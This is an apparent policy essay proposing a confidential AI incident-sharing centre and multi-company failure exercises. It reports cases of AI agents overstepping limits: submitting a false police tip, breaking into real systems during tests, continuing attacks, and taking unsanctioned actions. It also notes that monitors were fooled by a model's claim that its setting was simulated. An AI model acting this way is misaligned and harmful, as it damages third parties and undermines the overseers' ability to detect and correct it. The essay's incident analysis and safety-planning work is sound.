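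### What a warning could have told others

In the test, the model had to invent small tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out filling in forms. The model found a page with a tip form and claimed to have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description.

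A short warning would have been enough to tell other companies that an agent trying out tasks on live webpages had sent false information to a public body, and to advise them to check whether their own agents could submit forms. A developer running similar tests, or a business using the same model to browse the web, could have changed its agents' instructions that day and searched its records for forms they had already sent. Neither would have needed to know which police force or which murder was involved.

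How early Anthropic could have warned other companies depends on when it noticed the tip. If a monitor had flagged it within two days, they could have heard in July, about eleven weeks before the public did. If Anthropic found it only in early October, a confidential channel would have let them hear a few days before the public at most.

News of one company's incident can prompt another company to look for its own. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), OpenAI's July disclosure of the break-in at Hugging Face led Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests.

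The search missed a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models and developers' claims about their safety.

The same outside company had built the tests in all four cases. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with the outside company. If anyone had noticed the January break-in at the time, Anthropic could have fixed the connection before testing later models there. A sharing centre could also have asked whether other developers used the same company.

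These discoveries followed a public disclosure and a review by outsiders, so they do not prove that companies need a confidential channel. The argument for confidentiality is that it lets companies report before they are sure of the facts. In July Anthropic publicly described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation after finding that the models had disregarded considerable evidence that they were not in one. A company that expects to have to correct itself in public may prefer to finish its analysis before reporting, and meanwhile other companies keep running the same faulty test.

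### Whether investigations deter reporting

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, was already investigating AI companies when Anthropic published its October report. On 14 October, the FTC demanded documents on safety incidents from Anthropic and OpenAI (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Each demand was more than 50 pages long and also covered safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

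Florida also sued OpenAI in June, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not.

A lawyer could see a risk in reporting anything under these conditions. If a company reports a near miss in March and a similar failure hurts someone in June, the March report is evidence that the company knew of the danger. Reporting a near miss is especially risky because nobody outside the company would otherwise have heard of it.

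There is little public sign so far that companies have stopped disclosing. After Florida sued, OpenAI revealed the break-in in July and published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September. Anthropic published its October report four days after news that the FTC had confirmed its investigation. On 23 October, between the two FTC demands, the company released *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), a long analysis of how Claude Mythos 5 had misbehaved in a British government test.

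This evidence is weak, though. Anthropic had promised some of these publications before the demands arrived, and a company that must hand over its documents anyway gains less by keeping quiet. The state lawsuits mostly concern harm to people using a chatbot, so they may have little effect on reports about agents in tests. Outsiders also can't count the incidents that companies didn't disclose. Anthropic did leave out details in October, but it gave other reasons: the affected organisations had asked not to be named, and it did not want to expose weaknesses in their systems.

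An anonymous survey of security staff, like the one suggested for power companies, would be worth more than guesses from publication dates.

### What counts as an incident or a near miss

Under a workable rule, companies would report when an AI system does something its operator did not authorise and the action affects someone else's systems, data, money or safety. The false tip and the overstepping agent's login would both qualify. The rule also needs to cover failures like that of the escalating agents, in which each system works as intended.

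A near miss would be an action of the same kind that failed by luck or because the last safeguard stopped it. An agent that tries three old passwords and fails only because they have expired has had a near miss. Companies would not need to report routine blocks, such as an ordinary filter blocking a forbidden website.

Without such a limit, the centre would receive more reports than it could handle. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for closer review by Claude. That review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Companies should therefore review what their monitoring flags and report only the incidents they confirm, but they should not wait to learn why the model behaved as it did.

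Whether a company reports an incident should not depend on the model's intentions. METR (2026) rates incidents on two scales, one for how deceptive the agent was and one for how far it knowingly went beyond its user's limits. Both are useful for judging severity later, but investigating whether an agent knew it was crossing a limit can take months, and Anthropic's first answer was wrong. SAFE's draft rules sensibly leave intent out of the test for whether to report. The first report should separate what the system did from what the company thinks it was trying to do, so that the company can later correct its explanation without changing its account of what happened.

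### What a report should contain

The table fills in the main fields for the Philadelphia case from what Anthropic and the police have made public.

| Field | The false tip | How another company could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Search the records of its own agents built on that version |
| Task and instructions | Try out tasks on random webpages, with some actions forbidden but not form submissions | Look for the same gap in its own instructions |
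| Tools and permissions | Access to live websites, including their forms | Block submissions or use copies of the pages |
| Trigger | A murder page with a form for tips | Recreate the situation in a safe test |
| Effect | False information reached a police website, which marked it as spam | Judge how urgent the problem is |
| Other systems reached | One public body, told 81 days later | Look for similar organisations its own agents may have contacted |
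| Repair | Live access switched off for internal evaluations, and changes to training | Copy the repair or find a better one |

Reports of serious cases need two more fields. The first should list which safeguards were running and which of them missed the problem. When Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on the July incidents, they would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because they were misled by the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Any developer that relies on reading its models' reasoning would want to know about this weakness.

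The second is how often the behaviour recurs. In one of the July incidents, an internal research model broke into other people's accounts and stopped when it identified them as real. When Anthropic re-ran the model from earlier points in the transcript, the model usually continued the attack. Without the re-runs, another developer might have concluded that such a model could be trusted to stop by itself.

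Anonymity is harder to provide for AI companies than for utilities. A warning about "a utility in the western United States" could refer to hundreds of companies, but a warning that names Claude Haiku 4.5 identifies its developer. Removing the name would make the warning useless to businesses that run the model. The centre could name a model that is already on sale and hide the deployer. No outside business is using an unreleased model yet, so the centre could withhold its name and describe only the behaviour and the test.

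Deployers may also want their names kept from the developer. A small firm that depends on one company's model might hesitate to report the model's faults if the developer could identify the firm and retaliate with worse service. The developer still needs the technical details to repair the model, but the centre can ask the firm follow-up questions on the developer's behalf.

### What confidential detail can add

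Details that a company leaves out of its public account can matter a great deal, as a review published by METR in October 2026 shows. That August, Anthropic had argued in its *Risk Report* (2026), among other things, that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that argument using the internal version of the report.

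Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version could have reached the same conclusion about risk for the wrong reason. The difference matters because limited abilities will no longer provide protection once models become more capable, whereas good monitoring might continue to work.

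The review was fairly light and relied entirely on the company's own document, so it cannot show how well the monitoring worked in practice. Other developers did not see the examples either. But if the examples revealed a common weakness in monitoring, a sharing centre could have described the weakness to every developer without naming Anthropic.

METR's terms also suggest how a sharing centre could handle the details it removes from its warnings. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or cut parts of it, though it made no cuts. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could redact only non-public information. METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The centre could attach the same kind of note to its warnings, so readers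 would know when an important detail was missing.

### Who should run the centre

The Frontier Model Forum could start soonest, but it excludes deployers, who see many failures that developers do not. Outside testers would also need to be included. In the British incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs. The incident became public because the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that ran the test, reported it on 4 August.

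A government agency could provide secure facilities and intelligence about hostile states. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Hersman argues for a joint public-private centre and points to similar proposals from three think tanks. She is mainly concerned that people may misuse powerful models, for example to develop biological weapons. Companies cannot assess that threat well without classified information. But they do not need classified information to explain why an agent filled in the wrong form, and many would be less frank if officials were present.

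METR has experience with confidential material from competing companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). However, Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them.

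The lack of authority would matter less for a centre that only received voluntary reports, but the other two criticisms would still apply. METR also publishes judgements on developers' safety, so a company might fear that a candid report would later lead to a critical review, a problem Gyges does not raise. METR would then need a separation like the one NERC keeps between the E-ISAC and its enforcement staff.

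The best choice would be a separate not-for-profit organisation that neither regulates nor rates AI companies. The SAFE proposal comes closest, because the Linux Foundation hosts it and government agencies could only observe. Deployers, outside testers and people with no stake in the industry should hold most of the seats on the organisation's board. Fees could rise with a member's size, so that a hospital would pay less than a leading developer.

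### Why separation inside one body does less for AI

NERC runs the E-ISAC and also employs the enforcement staff whom utilities fear most, so keeping the two separate is valuable. AI companies have no single regulator in that position. The table lists some of the parties that might use a report against a company, and whether the centre's own rules could stop them.

| Who | What they could do | Would internal rules stop them? |
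|---|---|---|
| The centre's host, if it is also a regulator | Open a case | Yes, if staff obey the rules |
| The FTC | Demand the report and the company's own records | No |
| State attorneys general | Use the report as evidence in a lawsuit | No |
| People who say a model harmed them | Ask a court to order its release | No |
| Other parts of the federal government | Restrict a model's release or export | Only if they can get the report no other way |
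| Rival companies | Tell customers or officials | Only if members keep their promises |

In the earlier illustration, a company reported only if it put the risk of a penalty below 1%. If a utility sees a 2% risk, and NERC's enforcement staff account for 1.8 percentage points of it, a perfect wall would cut the risk to 0.2% and the utility would report. An AI company might see the same 2% risk spread evenly over five authorities and courts. A perfect wall around one of them would leave a 1.6% risk, so the company would not report. These numbers are invented, but any company with many possible opponents has the same problem.

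Events in June 2026 showed how quickly one company's report could affect another. On 12 June the US government forced Anthropic to take down two of its strongest models. A report by Amazon had raised fresh concerns among officials, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic said that the technique in question had revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. A source close to the company told Fox Business that in their first call, officials gave no details and asked Anthropic to withdraw one model within 90 minutes (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government.

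The government may have been right to worry and Amazon right to speak up. But Amazon also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, though the published accounts do not connect its report with the forum. A developer deciding what to tell its rivals could reasonably consider that one of them had given officials information that led to trouble.

The centre could receive demands for documents too. A person familiar with the FTC investigation told Axios that the agency would later send demands to third-party AI organisations. A centre holding candid reports from a dozen developers would be an obvious target, and no staff code of conduct could entitle it to refuse.

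Congress could provide stronger protection by barring regulators and courts from obtaining a voluntary report from the centre or using it against the company that sent it. Regulators and courts could still obtain the underlying facts, just as an auditor can still read a utility's patch records. Since 2005, US law has similarly treated hospitals' reports to approved patient-safety organisations as privileged, without extending that privilege to patients' medical records. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 would be a weak substitute, because it does not clearly cover a model's own misbehaviour.

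Until Congress acts, the centre can reduce the risk by keeping less information. Staff could delete the reporting company's name once they had asked their follow-up questions, perhaps after 30 days, but they would have to stop deleting when they had reason to expect a legal demand. Members could also agree not to use one another's reports in marketing or lobbying, and lose access if they did. These measures would limit what a leak or a rival could reveal, but would not help much against a determined prosecutor.

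### Keeping a public duty alongside the confidential channel

Confidentiality could let AI companies hide their failures. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip, but a company that had already told its competitors in confidence might feel less pressure to tell the police or the public. A confidential channel is therefore acceptable only if companies must still meet all their other duties.

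The law should require companies to report serious harm and clear signs of serious danger to a public authority, by a fixed deadline and under the company's name. The voluntary channel can take everything below that threshold, along with early clues about incidents above it. If an agent's false tip led officers to arrest the wrong person, the developer should have to report the harm publicly, but it could still tell the centre in confidence that a tired engineer had left a line out of the agent's instructions.

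Three rules would keep the confidential channel from weakening the public one:

- Sending a report to the centre never counts as a mandatory report and never extends the deadline for one.
- The company must tell the people or organisations it has affected, without waiting for the centre.
- A company that gives the same facts to a regulator keeps the protection for its voluntary report.

The last rule would avoid the flaw in the E-ISAC's code that can make a lawyer hesitate to contact both the E-ISAC and the FBI.

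The centre should also publish figures that let outsiders judge its members, such as how many companies reported anything during the year, how many incidents reached other people's systems, and how long companies took to tell those affected. If only two of twelve member developers ever sent a report, the public should know, even if the reports stayed secret.

### Other objections

A few large developers could still dominate the centre, because they would supply many of the reports and much of the money, and they employ most of the people who understand the newest models. They might define incidents so that faults in their products count as customers' mistakes. Giving deployers most of the votes would help only if deployers sent people with the time and knowledge to disagree. The centre would also need enough technical staff of its own to test developers' explanations.

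Antitrust law is a more manageable problem. Competitors may generally warn one another about a dangerous fault, but they risk breaking the law if they use the centre's meetings to agree on prices or release dates. If the centre finds that one supplier's tests keep leaving models connected to the internet, it can tell members what went wrong and let each decide what to do. But if the members agree to stop buying from that supplier, they may be organising an illegal boycott. The FTC enforces competition law as well as consumer protection, so a cautious centre would have a lawyer at every meeting and ask the government for written guidance before it opened.

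Some reports could help attackers, such as one containing a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, and every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. But most of the useful information in the Philadelphia case was harmless, since knowing that agents fill in forms doesn't help anyone attack a company. The centre could send a working attack only to the developers able to fix their models, and give everyone else a description and the date they can expect a fix by. The Traffic Light Protocol already has labels for limiting who receives information.

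Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often cannot see what their models do on other people's computers, so even a willing developer might have little to report. Businesses that run the models have records of their use, and the centre could accept their reports whether or not the developer had joined. The centre would have to publish its advice openly, because it would have no list of everyone who had downloaded the model.

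Foreign developers may stay out for political reasons. A Chinese company is unlikely to describe its failures to an organisation whose files a US agency can demand, and an American company may worry about telling a Chinese rival how to defeat its safeguards. The centre could still exchange public warnings with similar bodies abroad and accept reports about foreign models from local deployers. But it would miss whatever happened in those developers' own tests, where several of the worst known incidents of 2026 began.

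## How an AI-wide failure could be rehearsed

A warning from a sharing centre is useful only to a company that can act on it. A bank that learns its payment agent runs on a faulty model needs to know who is allowed to switch the agent off, what will replace it and whom to tell. Utilities practise such decisions in GridEx. Governments, think tanks and AI companies have run AI exercises since 2024, but none of the published exercises appears to have had many developers and deployers responding at once from their own workplaces.

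### The exercises held so far

CISA held the federal government's first AI tabletop exercise with private companies on 13 June 2024. More than 50 specialists spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, responding to a simulated security incident in an AI-enabled system, as CISA announced the next day. Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The agency kept the details secret at the time but later posted the scenario.

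Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted a second tabletop exercise. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, AI companies tried out a draft of the agency's information-sharing playbook there, alongside critical infrastructure companies that were bringing AI into their operations. CISA reported that specialists shaped the playbook by taking part in the two exercises. The second was the nearest anyone has come to rehearsing with developers and deployers together. Its main product was the finished playbook, and readers cannot tell from it how quickly the participants shared information.

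In 2025 the scenarios shifted from hacked AI systems to AI systems that nobody controlled, and most players were officials and analysts. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour games that RAND, a US research organisation, ran over two months starting that spring. Players acted as the president's senior national-security advisers. They first heard that a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and had to recommend a response without knowing who was behind it. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

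The players' advice depended on who or what they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to stop it from moving against Taiwan, but if an AI agent had escaped, they needed China's help to contain it. They therefore looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. In all four games they also wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines and leave the rest running, but they doubted that the government could do this. It would need help from the companies that build and operate the machines, and the players thought the United States had no plan for it.

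Those companies did not take part. Of the 50 participants in the four games, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts. So the games could show that officials would want to call the companies, but not whether anyone would answer or what the companies could do.

Two exercises by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, produced similar complaints. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a game in Washington that April, in which players took the parts of US agencies and foreign governments. The game began with unclear intelligence that a leading developer might have lost control of a model. One player said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events.

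That July, the institute brought leaders from AI developers together with former senior officials and people from civil society. The Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* says it did not go well. The industry leaders expected the officials to pick up powerful AI tools and act decisively. The officials answered that industry had the experts, and that the tools were unfamiliar and untrustworthy. This account comes from a letter to the institute's supporters, so it is an impression rather than a measured result, but it shows each group waiting for the other to act, a problem neither could have found by exercising alone.

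By October 2025, RAND had used its format for 52 games across nine scenarios, according to Girven, and industry leaders played in some of them. In one scenario, AI contributed to a biological crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better biological surveillance and early warning among the capabilities worth building. Researchers at Georgia Tech (2025) ran a separate exercise that combined AI-enabled biological threats with cyberattacks.

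Such games simplify by having one player represent many people. In a game based on *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, one player was the US president, another was a rogue AI and a third represented everybody who works on AI safety, according to the first-hand account *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. This is a good way to explore how a crisis might develop, but when one player represents hundreds of organisations, the game cannot reveal practical problems between them, such as out-of-date phone numbers.

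*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have also been planning in private for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. Their planning focused on educating members of Congress and influencing the laws that would follow. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios, and Anthropic declined to comment. Preparing for the political aftermath is reasonable, but it doesn't give developers practice in keeping their customers' services running with help from rivals.

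Banking may be the first industry to do better. In 2026 the G7 countries' finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities rehearsed a large cyberattack affecting all seven countries. They used the exercise to test improvements identified in earlier ones, including a similar exercise in 2024 (Bank of Canada, 2026). That was a general cyber exercise, but in October Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 would also hold joint exercises on AI-driven attacks, according to *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026).

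The official communiqué, as quoted in Radiocor's *G7*, was vaguer, recording only that ministers had discussed the cyber risks from leading AI models and ways to strengthen collective preparedness. Officials had announced no date for the exercises by 17 October, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). The plans concern attackers who use AI, and a bank can prepare well for those attackers and still not know what to do when its own agent's model goes wrong.

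Research has the same gap. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) found that work on losing control of AI deals almost entirely with prevention. It separates cases in which people could regain control, but only with extreme losses, from those in which they never could. Exercises are more useful for the first group, because quick, well-coordinated decisions could still reduce the losses. They are even more useful for ordinary failures, such as a bad software update, which are far more likely and leave everyone time to learn.

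### When one of three providers fails

Suppose that three providers run the models behind all the AI agents in a country. In this invented example, provider A carries 40 units of agent traffic, B carries 35 and C carries 25, and each could handle 20% more than its normal load. A faulty update then takes A out of service, and its customers need another provider for their 40 units.

B has room for seven more units and C for five. Together they can take 12, which leaves 28 units unserved. The country still has 72 of its 100 units, as long as B and C accept only what they can handle.

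Many businesses set their software to switch automatically to another provider when the first one fails. This is prudent for each business, but none knows how many others have chosen the same backup. If all of provider A's traffic moved at once and split between the two remaining providers according to their size, both would be far over their limits.

| Provider | Normal traffic | Most it can carry | Traffic after unlimited switching |
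|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 48 | Out of service |
| B | 35 | 42 | About 58 |
| C | 25 | 30 | About 42 |

B and C would each receive nearly 40% more than they could carry. Requests would slow down and fail, and automatic retries would add to the load. If both providers stopped working properly, the country could have much less than 72 units, and customers who had never used A would lose service too. This is the closest AI equivalent to a cascade on the grid.

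Limits on switching would prevent the overload, but someone would have to decide who gets the 12 spare units. Suppose 10 of A's 40 units do essential work, such as sorting urgent messages at hospitals, and the other 30 write advertisements and tidy spreadsheets. If B and C serve whoever arrives first, about three of the 10 essential units will get through on average. If they serve essential work first, all 10 will get through, leaving two units for the other work.

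To do that, B and C would have to know which requests were essential. A hospital could label its traffic as essential in advance, but an advertising agency that wanted better service could do the same. The providers would have to limit how much traffic each customer could label, or have someone check the labels. An exercise could reveal that a plan includes neither safeguard before a real failure does.

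The illustration leaves out some complications. A prompt written for A's model may work badly on B's, so a business that has never tested its backup may find that it doesn't work. B and C could also free up capacity by delaying some of their own customers' less urgent work. And A's model might keep running but give wrong answers, which can do more damage than an outage because customers' software wouldn't switch to a backup.

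### Two days of distributed play

An AI exercise modeled on GridEx could use that last complication as its common scenario. Suppose A's update makes agents assume that a payment has failed if it takes too long to confirm, so they send it again. A's tests miss the fault because their simulated bank always confirms payments quickly.

As in GridEx, each organisation would play from its usual workplace, and a central team would release the shared news. The team would also need a map of which companies use which models, cloud hosts and backups, since a bank and its provider would otherwise play inconsistent versions of the story. Reliability coordinators help with this in GridEx, but the team running an AI exercise would have to collect the information from scratch, and the map might be one of the exercise's most valuable results.

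The table lists six injects for the first day. The cloud host runs B's and C's models on its computers, and the regulator supervises banks.

| Time | Player | Inject | Decision it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:10 | Bank | Fourteen business customers complain that an AI agent has paid the same invoice twice | Whether to stop the agent before anyone knows the cause |
| 9:40 | Developer (A) | Three customers in different industries report repeated actions, but A's tests find nothing wrong | Whether to roll back the update, which would put the model out of service for four hours and restore an old security flaw |
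| 10:15 | Cloud host | Traffic to B and C passes their limits and is still rising | Whether to cap it, and whose requests to serve first |
| 10:45 | Bank | The backup model handles 47 of 50 test invoices correctly | Whether to use it, give the work to staff or delay payments |
| 11:30 | Regulator | Four banks report late payments and give four different causes | Whether to tell every bank to pause its payment agents |
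| 14:00 | Developer (A) | The old version is back, but some agents' saved notes still list completed payments as failed | When customers may safely restart their agents |

The 9:40 inject has no obviously right answer. Three reports could be a coincidence, and a rollback would cut off thousands of customers whose agents work properly. But each minute of delay allows more duplicate payments. The developer's staff will also find out whether they can reach the person allowed to order a rollback, and whether the three customers reported through a channel that someone was watching.

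The planners need a second version of the next few injects in case A decides to wait. In that version, traffic would not move to B and C at 10:15, so the number of duplicate payments would keep growing until A changed its mind or its customers stopped their agents. If a bank warns the others early, the planners should include fewer duplicates in those banks' later injects, so that players see some benefit from the warning.

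The 14:00 inject tests whether participants overlook something easy to miss: restoring the old model does not correct what agents wrote down while using the faulty one. An agent whose notes wrongly list a supplier as unpaid may pay that supplier again, even though the model is now sound. A developer that announced at 14:00 that the problem was over could set off a second wave of payments.

Planners should also take away any AI tools the players normally use that run on A's model. A security team that relies on an AI agent to search its records would lose that agent while investigating the failure. If the team has not searched records by hand for a year, it may be slow at it and might not know that until the exercise.

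The second day could start with a new report that B's model has a similar fault. Players would have to decide whether two developers had made the same error, whether an attacker was involved, or whether tired staff were seeing faults that weren't there. Small businesses could use a short kit with two or three injects, as small utilities do with GridEx-in-a-Box.

A first trial could be much smaller, with one developer, one cloud host, ten banks and their regulator. Banks already have some experience of joint exercises, and their supervisors can give them instructions. The regulator would have to promise not to penalise banks for what they did in the exercise, as NERC promised utilities in 2015, because otherwise the banks' lawyers might write most of the answers.

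### The executive tabletop

The people in the training rooms can stop an agent or cap a customer's traffic, but they cannot decide whether a hospital in one state should get service before a bank in another. The heads of AI developers, cloud companies and large deployers should work through such questions with senior officials, because officials would otherwise have to improvise answers during a crisis.

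*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on interviews and five tabletop exercises to argue that governments alone probably cannot manage the risks of very powerful AI in time, and that companies and civil society could fill some of the gaps. This is another reason to include businesses. A tabletop exercise with only former officials cannot test whether companies could fill those gaps, because nobody in the room can commit a company to anything.

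The leaders could start from the position at 11:30 on the first day, with A out of service and B and C full, and answer these questions:

- **Who may order a rollback?** A developer can withdraw its own update, but leaders should decide what happens if it refuses while several banks are losing money. They should also settle whether a customer may stay on the old version.
- **Whose service comes back first?** The providers' contracts may promise the best service to whoever pays most, and a hospital may be a small customer.
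- **May B turn away its own customers to help A's?** B might owe them compensation, and its shareholders might ask why it had helped a rival.
- **What can competitors agree on?** Dividing up traffic in an emergency could look like dividing up a market, so the companies may need the government's permission in advance.
- **When should the public know?** An early announcement would help people check their bank accounts, but it could also prompt businesses to abandon A faster than B and C can take them.
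- **Who decides that A is safe to use again?** A knows its model best but loses money every hour that it is closed.

After an hour or two, the facilitator could move the scenario forward ten days. A is running again, but a quarter of its customers refuse to return, and B has been at capacity since the failure. Leaders who had treated the failure as a problem lasting only a few hours would now have to consider whether the country could manage a second failure.

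The Institute for Security and Technology's July 2025 exercise suggests how the discussion could fail. Officials might assume that the developers will sort out the problem, while the developers wait for an official to tell them whose service matters most. The facilitator should therefore have the leaders each write down who would make each decision. If they name different people for a decision, or nobody, the organisers need to fix that.

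### Where the grid is a poor guide

Each area of the grid has a reliability coordinator in charge, control centres share their readings, and operators train to cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied. Utilities can therefore use most of GridEx to practise using powers they already have.

AI agents aren't divided into territories the way the grid is. A retailer's purchasing agent might use one company's model on another's computers, search the web with a third company's tool and pay through a bank. If it starts buying the wrong things, each of these companies might be able to stop it, but each could reasonably expect another to do so. Shared measurements are also scarce. Developers publish notices of their own outages, but these would not reveal that agents at 40 companies had started repeating payments.

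Many deployers may be unable to disconnect a model quickly. A June 2026 study by Wolters Kluwer found that 72% of banks lacked kill switches for their AI models and ways of reporting failures (Crosman, 2026, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*). Wolters Kluwer sells compliance software to banks, so it benefits if they worry about this. But even if the true figure were half as high, more than a third of banks would have no kill switch at 9:10, when the exercise requires them to decide whether to stop the agent. The officials in RAND's games had the same difficulty on a larger scale.

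A separate RAND essay applies the ideas of the sociologist Charles Perrow to AI agents. Perrow thought serious accidents were hard to avoid in systems whose parts interact unexpectedly and that leave people little time to step in. Agents that act on one another's outputs at high speed could have both features. The essay relies on argument rather than experiment, and companies can influence how well it applies. For example, a bank that holds large payments for an hour gives its staff time to notice duplicates.

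An AI failure can sometimes be easier to handle than a grid failure. Grid operators must match supply and demand continuously, but much of the work agents do can wait. If half of the 28 unserved units in the illustration were monthly reports and similar work, B and C could do some of it overnight. Developers can also often reload last week's version of a model, while a utility must repair or replace a burnt-out transformer.

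The lack of authority is harder to work around. In an exercise that copied GridEx, players would look for a coordinator who does not exist. The organisers could run the same failure twice, once under today's arrangements and once with a temporary coordinator whom B, C and the cloud host had agreed to obey. The companies would have a good reason to create the role if the second run kept much more essential work going, and could avoid setting up another body if it made little difference.

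### Running real agents in a simulation

GridEx planners have to estimate the results of players' decisions, whereas AI companies can run copies of real agents against simulated banks, shops and suppliers, introduce a fault and record what happens.

For the payment scenario, the organisers could build a closed network with a thousand agents, invented bank accounts and limited-capacity versions of the three providers. They could run it 100 times with unlimited switching and 100 times with caps, changing the mix of work each time. The results would be better evidence than a planner's guess about whether caps keep about 72 units running or retries still overwhelm B and C.

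Researchers have already used this approach on a small scale. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, deliberately introduced errors into the work of agents solving tasks in teams. Performance fell by 5.5% when one agent directed two others that could also talk to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two arrangements they tested. The models were much weaker than today's, so the percentages may not hold, but a company could use the method to compare ways of organising its own agents.

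A backup model from another developer may also share the original model's faults. For *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere built a simulated market in which customers' agents bought from businesses' agents. All the models they tested strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering a better product. Switching from one of these models to another would not have removed the fault. An exercise should therefore test whether the backup model makes the same mistake before counting it as spare capacity.

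Simulation could also help with failures that no single company would notice in its own records, such as the escalating orders between a retailer's agent and a wholesaler's. The organisers can see both agents' orders, so they can measure how often the escalation starts and test whether a simple limit on repeat orders stops it.

The organisers would have to keep the agents inside the exercise network, or they could repeat the setup error that let Anthropic's models reach real systems. Someone who did not build the network should confirm that it has no outside connection, and the agents should never receive real passwords or account numbers. Agents might behave differently if they realise the bank is fake. Repeating a few tasks with more realistic records would give some idea of how much this matters.

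Simulated agents cannot replace the people in distributed play. They would not show that the bank's head of payments was on a plane, or that a developer's lawyer wanted to read the warning before it went out. The best exercise would connect the simulation to the live players. When the cloud host's staff cap traffic at 10:25, the organisers could enter the cap into the simulation and give the bank the resulting service level. Players would then face the consequences of their decisions, and the planners would have less to invent.

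### Measuring performance

An AI exercise could depend less on surveys than GridEx does, because computers could record much of what happens. The table lists suggested data to record in the payment scenario.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Time to detection | From the first duplicate payment until somebody identifies the model as the likely cause |
| Time to notify others | From detection until half of the other affected organisations have received a usable warning |
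| Time to containment | From detection until the last faulty agent stops making payments |
| Share of service kept | Units of correct work done, as a share of normal |
| Share of essential service kept | The same for work labelled essential before the exercise |
| Harm done | Number and value of duplicate payments |
| Unnecessary shutdowns | Healthy agents that players stopped, and for how long |

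The organisers should compare the service players kept running with the most they could have kept running. In the illustration, players could have kept at most 72 of the normal 100 units running without delaying any work, so those who kept 60 would have achieved about 83% of the best possible result. A group that kept 60 when all 100 were available would have done much worse.

The exercise needs more than one measure of performance, because a bank could get an excellent time to containment by switching off every agent at the first complaint, leaving thousands of suppliers unpaid. Counting unnecessary shutdowns would discourage this. The organisers could also include a false alarm, such as duplicate payments caused by an ordinary fault in one bank's accounting software. Players who blamed the model and warned the whole industry would see how much trouble a false warning causes.

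Detection times in an exercise can also be misleading, because players expect something to go wrong. The bank might connect 14 complaints in 20 minutes during the exercise but take three hours on an ordinary day. To measure this difference, a few companies could agree to receive a surprise inject within the three months after the exercise. Only a senior manager at each company would know about it, and it would stay clearly separate from real payments.

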